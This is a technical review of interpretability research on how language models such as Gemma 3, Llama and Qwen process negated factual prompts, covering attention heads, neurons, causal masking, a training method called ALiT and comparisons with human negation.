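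Removing L25H8's output on the 1,540 negated prompts raised the affirmative answer's log-probability by 1.47 and lowered the alternative's by 0.49, so the head works against the affirmative answer on these prompts. This fits poorly with the head supporting all cities about equally, because removing it should then have made both "Madrid" and "Paris" less likely.

L25H8 may carry the negation itself from the relation tokens to the answer position. It is in the layers where the path between those positions had its largest effect. Later components would then need the head's output to lower the score of "Madrid". Patching only what L25H8 reads from the relation tokens, and measuring the scores of many cities, could separate this role from general support for the category.

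Two other heads in this group also favour the alternative over the affirmative answer. Restoring L31H12 to its affirmative output lowered the alternative's first-token logit relative to the affirmative answer's by 0.38, and restoring L26H3 lowered it by 0.13, so neither head raises every city equally. L31H12 seems to have a mixed role, since the change in its output under negation raises the category's answers on average but lowers the affirmative answer relative to the others.

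### Neurons that favour an alternative and lower "Madrid"

Restoring the 256 neurons weakens the model's preference for its chosen alternative over other answers of the same kind, and amplifying their changes strengthens it. The neurons tend to promote the same few candidates within a category even when the affirmative answer differs. Yoon and colleagues link this to the model's negation bias, its tendency to give the same answer to many negated questions.

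The neurons that do this vary with the kind of question. The researchers chose a separate top 256 for each of 72 kinds, and on average these sets shared only 21.5% of their neurons with the general set.

The neurons do more than promote an alternative answer. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the change that negation makes to each neuron's activation, the log-probability of the affirmative answer ("Madrid") fell by 8.26 and that of the alternative ("Paris") fell by 1.06, so the answer gap grew by 7.20. The researchers attribute this result mainly to suppression of the affirmative answer.

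The restoration results also give no sign that the heads specialise in suppressing one answer and the neurons in promoting another. The affirmative answer accounts for 60% of the change in the gap for the five heads and 62% for the neurons. These shares are approximate because the probabilities of all continuations sum to one, so "Paris" can lose probability just because "Madrid" has gained it.

The doubling does not show whether the neurons subtract from the score of "Madrid" in a normal negated run. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to that score on the affirmative prompt and 1 on the negated one. Doubling the change would take its contribution to −1, so the neuron would subtract from the score only because of the intervention.

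It would not be unusual for late neurons to actively suppress tokens. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found that neurons that raise the probability of a set of related tokens become more common after the middle layers, while neurons that lower it become much more common at the very end. These suppressing neurons activate far more often when the next word belongs to the set they lower, so they may keep the model from being overconfident, whether or not the text contains negation.

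Gemma's neurons are more complex than GPT-2's. Each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, which measure how well the residual stream matches two different directions. One of these numbers, the gate, passes through a non-linear function before the multiplication. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the directions such neurons read with the direction they write. In all 12 models they studied, including two versions of Gemma 2, neurons in the early and middle layers tended to strengthen what they detected, while those in later layers tended more towards removing it.

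Some of these neurons remove a direction only when the gate detects something else. Such a neuron could remove "Madrid" only when the negation signal is present, so the suppression would depend on both the fact and the "not". The weights of Yoon and colleagues' 256 neurons would show whether any of them work this way.

### Separating the category from the choice within it

To see what the heads and neurons change together, Yoon and colleagues looked for two kinds of information in the residual stream at the answer position: what kind of answer the question needs, and which answer of that kind the model prefers. They used distributed alignment search, the method Doan and colleagues applied to polarity, and trained it only on prompts without negation. It learns four perpendicular directions, stored in a matrix U, and swaps only the part of the vector that lies along them:

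h patched = h(x) + U Uᵀ (h(x′) − h(x))

For the choice of answer, x might be "What is the capital of Spain?" and x′ "What is the capital of France?". Training adjusts U until the swap makes the model more likely to answer "Paris" to the question about Spain. For the category, x and x′ ask for different kinds of answer, such as a city and a sport. Training then raises the probability of two sample answers of the second kind, without requiring the answer to x′.

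The table shows how far each swap moved Gemma 3 12B's preference towards the answer or category of the other prompt, as a percentage of the difference in preference between the two prompts.

| What the swap should change | Layer | Learned directions (%) | Random directions (%) | Whole vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which city | 38 | 32.2 | 0.1 | 69.8 |
| Which person | 42 | 32.4 | 0.2 | 74.2 |
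| Which religion | 44 | 37.5 | 0.2 | 85.8 |
| Which sport | 40 | 33.9 | 0.0 | 62.4 |
| Which category | 27 | 74.3 | −1.7 | 108.8 |

Swapping the category directions between two prompts of the same kind moved the preference between their particular answers by only 4.6%. The category directions therefore carry little information about the choice within a category.

Yoon and colleagues then kept the directions fixed and compared each affirmative prompt with its negated version. Negation had little effect on the category coordinates but moved the coordinates for the choice. Within a category, it tended to move them the same way even when the affirmative answers differed. This shift favoured the answer the model gave most often under negation, which is the same bias that appeared in the neurons.

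Learned directions can exaggerate how cleanly a model separates two kinds of information. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared them with swaps of the whole vector at 18,221 places in six small models. Directions trained to make the target answer more likely had a significantly larger effect than the whole vector at 16,489 of these places. They show that most of this excess comes from the training objective, which rewards ever larger effects. In Gemma 3 12B, every learned direction has a smaller effect than the whole vector, so this sign of exaggeration is absent. In Qwen3.5-9B, though, the category directions had an effect of 103.5%, compared with 67.9% for the whole vector.

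The comparison with negated prompts also has two weaknesses. Yoon and colleagues point out that small changes in the category coordinates do not prove that the model still uses those coordinates under negation. In addition, they validated the category directions in layer 27 but the choice directions in layers 38 to 44. If the comparison used those same layers, it measured the category before L31H12, L31H13 and L34H13 had acted, so these heads' effects could appear only in the choice coordinates. Measuring both kinds of information in layer 27 and again in layer 40 would show whether negation leaves the category information unchanged.

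### Why the model still repeats "Madrid"

The experiments so far used prompts on which Gemma gave a suitable alternative. To study failures, Yoon and colleagues compared 1,272 negated prompts from PopQA and RippleEdits on which the model had either changed its answer (a success) or repeated it (a failure). L31H13 responded to the negation in both cases, but less in failures. Its attention to the subject fell from 36.3% on the affirmative prompt to 8.6% on the negated one in successes, and from 38.1% to 17.2% in failures.

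Harder questions do not fully explain the difference. For 150 questions, the model succeeded with some negation words and failed with others. On these questions, L31H13's attention to the subject averaged 8.5% when the model succeeded and 16.2% when it failed. A weak response to "never" could make the model fail on a question that it handles correctly with "not".

This comparison doesn't show that the remaining attention causes the repetition, so the researchers intervened on 606 prompts where the model repeated its answer. They removed everything that five heads (L31H13, L27H5, L26H13, L27H7 and L31H6) read from the subject at the answer position. These were the heads whose attention to the subject fell most in the training data. They also doubled the changes in the 256 neurons, and tried both interventions together. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model still repeated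 the affirmative answer.

| Model | Heads (%) | Neurons (%) | Both (%) | Both, compared with random components (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.2 | 75.8 | 66.7 | −30.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.9 | 58.6 | 57.6 | −40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2 | 63.7 | 64.0 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7 | 60.0 | 54.3 | −43.7 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is active in failures but too weak. The neuron results support this, since amplifying the changes already present overturns about four in ten of Gemma 3 12B's failures. The head results don't support it. Removing these heads' access to the subject is a stronger intervention than any reduction in attention, yet the model still repeats its answer in 94.9% of cases. Combining the head and neuron interventions lowers the repeat rate by only one point more than the neuron intervention alone. The 17.2% of attention that L31H13 still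 gives to the subject is therefore more a sign of failure than a cause.

Not repeating "Madrid" is also a weak criterion for success. In successful cases, doubling the neurons' changes made the alternative less likely too, so some of the new answers could be unsuitable. For the failures, Yoon and colleagues report how often the affirmative answer remained and how its probability changed, but not what replaced it.

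Models repeat confident answers more often, so failures might also occur because the heads extract "Madrid" more strongly. The researchers tested this by removing what the same kind of heads read from the subject on affirmative prompts and measuring how much log-probability the answer lost. In Gemma 3 12B, the answer lost 0.084 on questions where the model succeeded under negation and 0.047 where it failed. The 95% confidence interval for this difference includes zero, as it does in Llama and Qwen. In Gemma 3 4B, the answer lost clearly less on failures (0.28) than on successes (1.19).

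Stronger extraction through these heads does not explain the failures in any of the four models. Support for a confident answer could come through other heads, or from MLP layers that build on the heads' output. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to late attention that favours the affirmative answer, which could include heads outside the five tested here. Switching off all late attention on the examples Gemma 3 gets wrong, as they did in other models, would test that explanation more directly.

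### Training for stronger corrections

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It demands a larger correction when the model is more confident in its affirmative answer. For each pair of prompts, the method works as follows:

1. Run the original model on both prompts and record the logits for the first token of the answer.
2. On the affirmative prompt, measure the lead m of the top token over the second.
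3. Extend the change that negation made to the logits by a factor β: target = affirmative logits + β × (negated logits − affirmative logits).
4. Choose the smallest β of at least 1 for which some other token leads the original top token by m.
5. Train the model to match the resulting probabilities on the negated prompt, while penalising changes to its answers on the affirmative one.

Suppose "Madrid" and "Paris" have logits of 10 and 6 on the affirmative prompt, so m is 4. On the negated prompt, their logits are 8 and 7. The formula then gives "Madrid" a target of 10 − 2β and "Paris" a target of 6 + β. "Paris" leads by 4 when β is 8/3, which gives targets of about 4.7 and 8.7. The method caps β at 20. If negation moves the logits in a direction that can never produce the required lead, the method leaves β at 1 and adds no extra correction.

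The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA and tested it on held-out PopQA questions and the five other benchmarks. They compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give an answer borrowed from another question of the same type. Unlikelihood training only makes the affirmative answer less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer a borrowed answer to the affirmative one. In the table, diversity is 100% minus the share of the most common answer within a category.

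| Method | Answer changed, PopQA (%) | Answer changed, other benchmarks (%) | Changed answers of the right kind, other benchmarks (%) | Diversity, PopQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.1 | 46.9 | 96.6 | 90.9 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 85.0 | 97.6 | 86.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 8.0 |
| Unlikelihood training | 100.0 | 89.4 | 57.7 | 75.2 |
| DPO | 100.0 | 99.2 | 52.6 | 73.6 |

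Unlikelihood training and DPO almost always change the answer on PopQA, but on the other benchmarks only a little over half of their changed answers are suitable. Supervised fine-tuning gives suitable answers slightly more often than ALiT, but it repeats the same few. On PopQA, its most common answer accounts for 92% of predictions within a category, so it has largely learned a fixed reply for each category. With ALiT, the average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%, and accuracy on questions without negation barely changed.

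A fixed reply fails whenever it matches the affirmative answer. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8% in those cases and raised it from 53.2% to 94.8% in the others. For ALiT, Yoon and colleagues report increases to 40.2% and 67.1% in the same two groups. Both figures are well below the 85.0% and 96.6% in their main results, although an overall rate should lie between the rates of its groups. The two sets of figures probably cover different prompts or different versions of the trained model, so it is unclear how far ALiT reduces the negation bias.

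ALiT's success shows that negation usually shifts Gemma's logits towards a suitable answer, and that this shift often just needs to be larger. It is much weaker evidence about the role of L31H13 or the 256 neurons. The method uses only the model's outputs, so the link between confidence and repetition would have been enough to suggest it, whichever components were responsible. Yoon and colleagues don't compare ALiT with a version that requires the same lead on every question, which would test whether adapting to confidence matters. They also don't report whether the same heads and neurons respond more strongly to negation after training.

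Even a remedy aimed at particular components would be weak evidence that those components normally process negation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that a successful edit in one place doesn't rule out making the same change elsewhere. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) edited 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, chosen because probes had linked them to truthfulness. The best edit they found made the model's answers about as truthful as fine-tuning across all the heads did. But the best edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well, and so did editing a single head, for five of the 24 heads they tried.

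## Whether the affirmative fact is still recalled under negation

A left-to-right model that reads "The capital of Spain is not" processes "Spain" without information about the later "not", so the negation cannot affect what the model recalls at that token. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the negation comes first and could change that recall. Whether the model still recalls the affirmative fact under negation therefore depends on word order and token position.

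### When the subject comes before "not"

In Yoon and colleagues' prompt "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", the affirmative answer is "association football player". The word "not" has no effect at "Chiesa" because it comes later in the prompt. In Geva and colleagues' equations for attention, the model sets a head's score to −∞ wherever a position would attend to a later one, and the softmax turns that score into a weight of exactly zero. The vector at a position after layer ℓ therefore depends only on the vectors at that position and earlier ones after layer ℓ − 1.

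The affirmative and negated prompts have the same tokens up to "is". Because attention is causal, the vectors at those positions are the same at every layer, as are the keys, values and MLP outputs at "Chiesa", apart from possible rounding errors. If the MLP layers at "Chiesa" add "football" to the residual stream in the affirmative run, they also add it in the negated run. With this word order, negation therefore can't work by preventing recall at the subject.

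The argument also covers the word "is". In "The capital of Spain is not", the text up to "is" is the whole affirmative prompt. A language model computes a prediction at every position, so at "is" it recalls the attributes of Spain, extracts "Madrid" and predicts it, exactly as it would if the prompt ended there. Late attention heads at "not" can read this result. "Madrid" can therefore reach the answer position from "is" as well as from "Spain". (This does not apply to "isn't" if the tokenizer has no separate token for "is" in it.)

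| Position | "The capital of Spain is not" | "What is not the capital of Spain?" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("Spain") | Same as without "not" | Can differ |
| "is" | Same as without "not", including the prediction of "Madrid" | Same as without "not", but the subject has not appeared yet |
| Answer position | Can differ | Can differ |

Even when recall at the subject is unchanged, "Madrid" may not reach the answer position. Geva and colleagues found that the attention heads that extract an attribute often encode the link between subject and attribute in their weights. Part of recalling that Madrid is Spain's capital may therefore happen only when a head at the answer position reads from "Spain", and "not" can interfere with that step.

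In the benchmark, the subject comes before the negation word in some pairs and after it in others. The unfinished sentences from RippleEdits make up about 13% of the pairs, and the questions can have either order. For example, the subject comes first in "In what city was Picasso not born?". Negation can therefore change recall at the subject only in the pairs where the negation word comes first.

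The argument does not apply to models with bidirectional attention. In BERT, the vector at "Spain" can contain information about a "not" that comes later. The same can hold for diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the facts readable from the subject tokens in such a model depend on what those tokens receive from the relation words in early attention. A negation word could influence the subject tokens in the same way, but the experiment concerns only relation words.

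### When "not" comes before the subject

In "What is not the capital of Spain?", heads at "Spain" can attend to "not". Zhou and colleagues could detect "not" by layer 4 at the last token of a concept that followed it, so the vectors there change. This change may not affect the recall of "Madrid". Doan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B stores whether a statement is negated separately from the event it describes. A model could likewise mark "Spain" as part of a negated question without altering Spain's attributes.

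*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a 2026 workshop paper, traces negation in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 through the relation information to the last position. Later layers move the prediction away from the affirmative answer, partly by reducing attention to the subject. The paper argues against a separate late switch that flips the answer at the last position. It suggests that models handle negation poorly because negation requires several changes to the usual recall process, rather than because they lack access to the word "not".

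These findings are evidence against the simplest form of late suppression, in which the model completes the affirmative recall at the answer position and then reverses it. They do not show whether negation changes recall at the subject. The MLP layers could still recall "Madrid" at "Spain" as usual, with less of that information reaching the answer position.

In the question, the model can combine negation with the relation at "the capital of", but in "The capital of Spain is not" it can do so only at "not" or later, because "not" comes after the relation.

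### Less attention or different content?

A head's contribution from "Spain" is its attention weight α multiplied by a transformed value vector v. If α′ and v′ are the weight and value in the negated run, the total change is

α′v′ − αv = (α′ − α)v + α(v′ − v) + (α′ − α)(v′ − v)

The first term is the effect of the weight alone, the second is the effect of the content alone, and the third arises only when both change.

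When the subject comes first, v′ equals v and only the first term remains. When "not" comes first, all three terms can contribute.

Yoon and colleagues intervened separately on attention weights and values, and they concluded from this that the weights matter more. The appendix they cite gives no separate figures for the two, and it states that the overall gap shift for the subject tokens cannot show whether retrieval was reduced or the retrieved information changed. An average over the six benchmarks would also somewhat favour attention weights, because content cannot change in the RippleEdits prompts.

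The claim is plausible for L31H13 in Gemma 3 12B, whose attention to the subject falls from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeds. If the value's support for "Madrid" also fell, from 1 to 0.8, the head's contribution would drop from 0.363 to about 0.069, a change of −0.294. The fall in attention alone would account for −0.277 and the fall in the value's support alone for −0.073, while their interaction would add back 0.055. Because attention drops so much, even a 20% loss of content would make little difference to this head. But the head has only a small effect on the answer, and content could matter more for heads whose attention changes less.

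Even if an experiment attributes the effect of negation to attention weights, the vector at "Spain" may still have changed. Each weight depends on a key computed from that vector, so if "not" changes the vector, the key can match the head's query less well, and the head will attend to "Spain" less. An experiment that swaps only weights and values would count this as an attention effect. To find out where the change begins, researchers would have to swap the queries at the answer position and the keys at "Spain" separately.

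### Relation before entity

If information about the relation reaches the answer position before the answer "Madrid" does, negation could act at that earlier stage and change which fact the model retrieves. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured this order in four models, using eight kinds of prompt about capitals, languages, plurals, chemical symbols and other relations, but none of the prompts contained negation.

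For each pair of prompts, Agarwal replaced the vector at the answer position with its value from the other prompt. A swap from a prompt about the language of France into "The capital of France is" tests the relation, and succeeds if the model outputs "French". A swap from a prompt about the capital of Japan tests the entity, and succeeds if the model outputs "Tokyo". Agarwal tested every second layer and looked for where more than 40% of swaps succeeded in two consecutive tested layers.

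| Model | Number of layers | Relation swap succeeds from layer | Entity swap succeeds from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The order was the same in all four models for thresholds from 20% to 50%, although the exact layers changed. In Llama-3-8B, the gap shrank from 14 layers at the 20% threshold to 6 at 50%.

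A control shows that the middle-layer vectors carry the relation rather than a finished answer. Agarwal inserted the vector from a prompt about the language of Japan into the prompt about the capital of France. At the layer where this worked best, each model combined the language relation with France and output "French" in 79% to 86% of cases, and "Japanese" in at most 11%.

Information about the entity is available at its own position much earlier than at the answer position. In the early and middle layers, swapping the vector at "France" for the one at "Japan" changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while swaps at the answer position changed it in about 2.4%. In the late layers, swaps at the entity changed the answer in only 2% to 4% of cases, while swaps at the answer position changed it in 88% to 97%.

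In Llama 3.1 8B, Zhou et al. and Yoon et al. found that negation mattered most at the answer position around layers 13 and 14. Those layers fall between the two transitions that Agarwal found in the closely related Llama-3-8B. Negation may therefore change the request while "Madrid" is still mainly at the subject. This fits weakened extraction, or constructing an alternative, better than late suppression. In "The capital of Spain is not", heads at "not" would also get little of "Madrid" from "is" until about layer 20.

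The transition at layer 20 marks when the answer is strong enough for the swap to succeed, not when it first arrives. After a swap at the answer position, later heads can still read "France" and restore "Paris", so the inserted answer must outweigh whatever those heads add. Weaker support for "Madrid" could therefore be present several layers earlier. Repeating Agarwal's swaps on negated prompts would show whether negation delays the entity's answer, reduces its effect or leaves its timing and effect unchanged.

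### Ironic rebound

People told not to think of a white bear may think of it more, which psychologists call ironic rebound. In language models, "not" might similarly make the affirmative answer more accessible. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 5,000 prompts. Each prompt named a topic, added an instruction such as "Do not mention sheep", and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. This text continued the topic, repeated earlier content, or was grammatical but nearly empty filler.

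The researchers measured how probable the forbidden word was after distractors of different lengths, relative to its probability after the longest 5%:

Δ = log₂ P(word) − average log₂ P(word after the longest distractors)

A value of 1 bit means the word is twice as probable as in the baseline. The table gives the average over all lengths for five of the models, with negative values counted as zero.

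| Model | Text on the topic (bits) | Filler (bits) | Repetition (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Mann and colleagues conclude that a "do not mention" instruction makes the forbidden word more likely, but the instruction also contains that word. Models often repeat words that have just appeared, so "sheep" could be more probable shortly after "Do not mention sheep" for the same reason it would be after "Mention sheep". The comparison with the longest distractors shows that the effect fades with distance, but it doesn't separate the effect of "not" from the effect of the mention. The researchers' neutral prompts don't separate them either, because they omit the whole instruction.

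They then disabled each of the more than 1,000 heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one at a time. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The strongest suppressing heads were in layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifying heads in layers 12 to 17. This roughly matches the order in Llama 3.1 8B, where attention around layer 14 helps with negation and attention around layer 17 works against it. But the amplifying heads could simply be copying recent words, whether or not the prompt contains "not".

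Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared forbidding a concept with requesting it and with leaving it out. They took 136 requests such as "Describe an arctic environment" and either left them unchanged, asked for a white bear to be included, or added "Do not mention white bear". Two other versions forbade a paraphrase or an unrelated concept. They then used probes to estimate how strongly the concept was present in the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. At the tokens associated with the concept, the average probe score in layer 4 was 0.883 when the instruction forbade the concept, 0.873 when the instruction requested it, and 0.073 when the concept was absent.

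The nearly equal scores for the forbidden and requested concepts suggest that "not" did little to weaken the concept at its own tokens in that early layer. At the last token of the prompt, the forbidden concept was easiest to detect in the first few layers and then faded, while the requested concept remained detectable. Across models and ways of combining token vectors, the requested concept usually scored highest, followed by the forbidden concept and then the absent one, so Ramnauth and Scassellati found no consistent evidence for the strong form of ironic rebound.

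The concept appeared in 48.3% of generated answers when requested, 10.0% when the prompt did not mention it and 0% when forbidden. The 0% figure is also evidence against rebound, but it may be too low. The researchers excluded answers containing the forbidden concept from their analyses of suppression, and if they did the same here, the figure would be 0% however often the concept appeared.

More basically, these instructions contain the word they forbid, so the model does not have to recall it, whereas "The capital of Spain is not" does not contain "Madrid". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a closer case in *Forbidden Facts*. They told Llama-2 chat models to complete a factual statement truthfully but forbade the correct answer, which often led to incorrect answers. They divided the model into more than 1,000 components and found that about 35 were enough to reliably produce the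 full suppression of the correct answer. Since an instruction has to name the word it forbids, some of these components could respond to that word instead of acting on the recalled fact.

### Comparison with human negation

Yoon and colleagues contrast their findings with accounts in which people first retrieve the affirmative meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude. Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues found some support for this sequence in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (2024). In one experiment, 78 participants read phrases such as "really not good" and moved a mouse to rate their meaning. For negated phrases, the mouse first moved towards the adjective's own meaning between 450 and 580 milliseconds after the adjective appeared, then towards the opposite meaning from 700 milliseconds. A replication with 55 people showed the same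 order. The final ratings of "not good" were less negative than those of "bad".

The researchers also recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity in 26 participants. A classifier trained to distinguish adjectives such as "good" and "bad" in affirmative phrases also worked on negated phrases, so "not good" did not produce the same pattern as "bad". In a second analysis, negation briefly made the adjectives harder to distinguish, between 130 and 190 milliseconds after they appeared. Zuanazzi and colleagues conclude that negation weakens the representation of an adjective without inverting it. Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024), in *"Not" in the brain and behavior*, point out that some similarity between "really good" and "not good" should be expected because participants see the same word in both.

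The contrast with language models is less clear than Yoon and colleagues' main text suggests. They acknowledge in an appendix that, according to later research, people need not process the affirmative meaning and the negation strictly in sequence. Context and available alternatives can influence the meaning as it forms. The adjective experiments also did not require anyone to recall a fact or name an alternative. Negating an adjective differs from negating a sentence, since "not good" leaves a range of possible meanings while "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" is false.

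Causal masking guarantees that the recalled fact is available at "Spain" when "not" comes later. This doesn't show that the model uses the fact to exclude "Madrid", so it doesn't make the model human-like either.

### Measuring recall at the subject

An experiment could test the open case, in which "not" comes before the subject, with facts that the model answers correctly without negation:

1. Write each fact in both word orders, as in "The capital of Spain is not" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Add versions with "indeed" in place of "not", so that the tokens after it keep the same positions, and versions with neither word.
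2. At the last subject token, measure the share of the top-scoring words that are attributes of Spain in every layer, as Geva and colleagues did for affirmative prompts. Also measure the score of "Madrid" relative to other capitals, because negation could weaken that one attribute and leave the rest unchanged.
3. In the negated question, replace the MLP outputs at the subject tokens with those from the "indeed" version, in windows of neighbouring layers. Repeat the exchange in the opposite direction, and report the scores of "Madrid" and the alternative separately.
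4. Do the same with the attention outputs at the subject tokens.

For "The capital of Spain is not", the measurements at "Spain" must match those from the plain affirmative prompt, so a difference beyond rounding would mean there is a mistake in the setup. In the question, a weaker score for "Madrid" at "Spain" would be evidence that negation affects recall itself. If the affirmative MLP outputs then raised the score for "Madrid" at the answer position, that would show the loss matters for the answer. Little change in either measurement would support the view that recall is intact and negation affects how the answer position uses the recalled fact.

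The fourth step matters because MLP layers do not dominate recall in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the last subject token. Patching only MLP outputs could therefore miss much of the effect in these models.

In "The capital of Spain is not", patching the activations at "Spain" between the two runs would have no effect, because they are identical in both. Researchers could instead replace the MLP outputs at "Spain" with their average over many other countries, which would remove much of the information specific to Spain. If the recalled fact still favors "Madrid" under negation, this replacement should lower the score of "Madrid" relative to other capitals. If the model uses the fact to exclude "Madrid", the replacement should raise that relative score.
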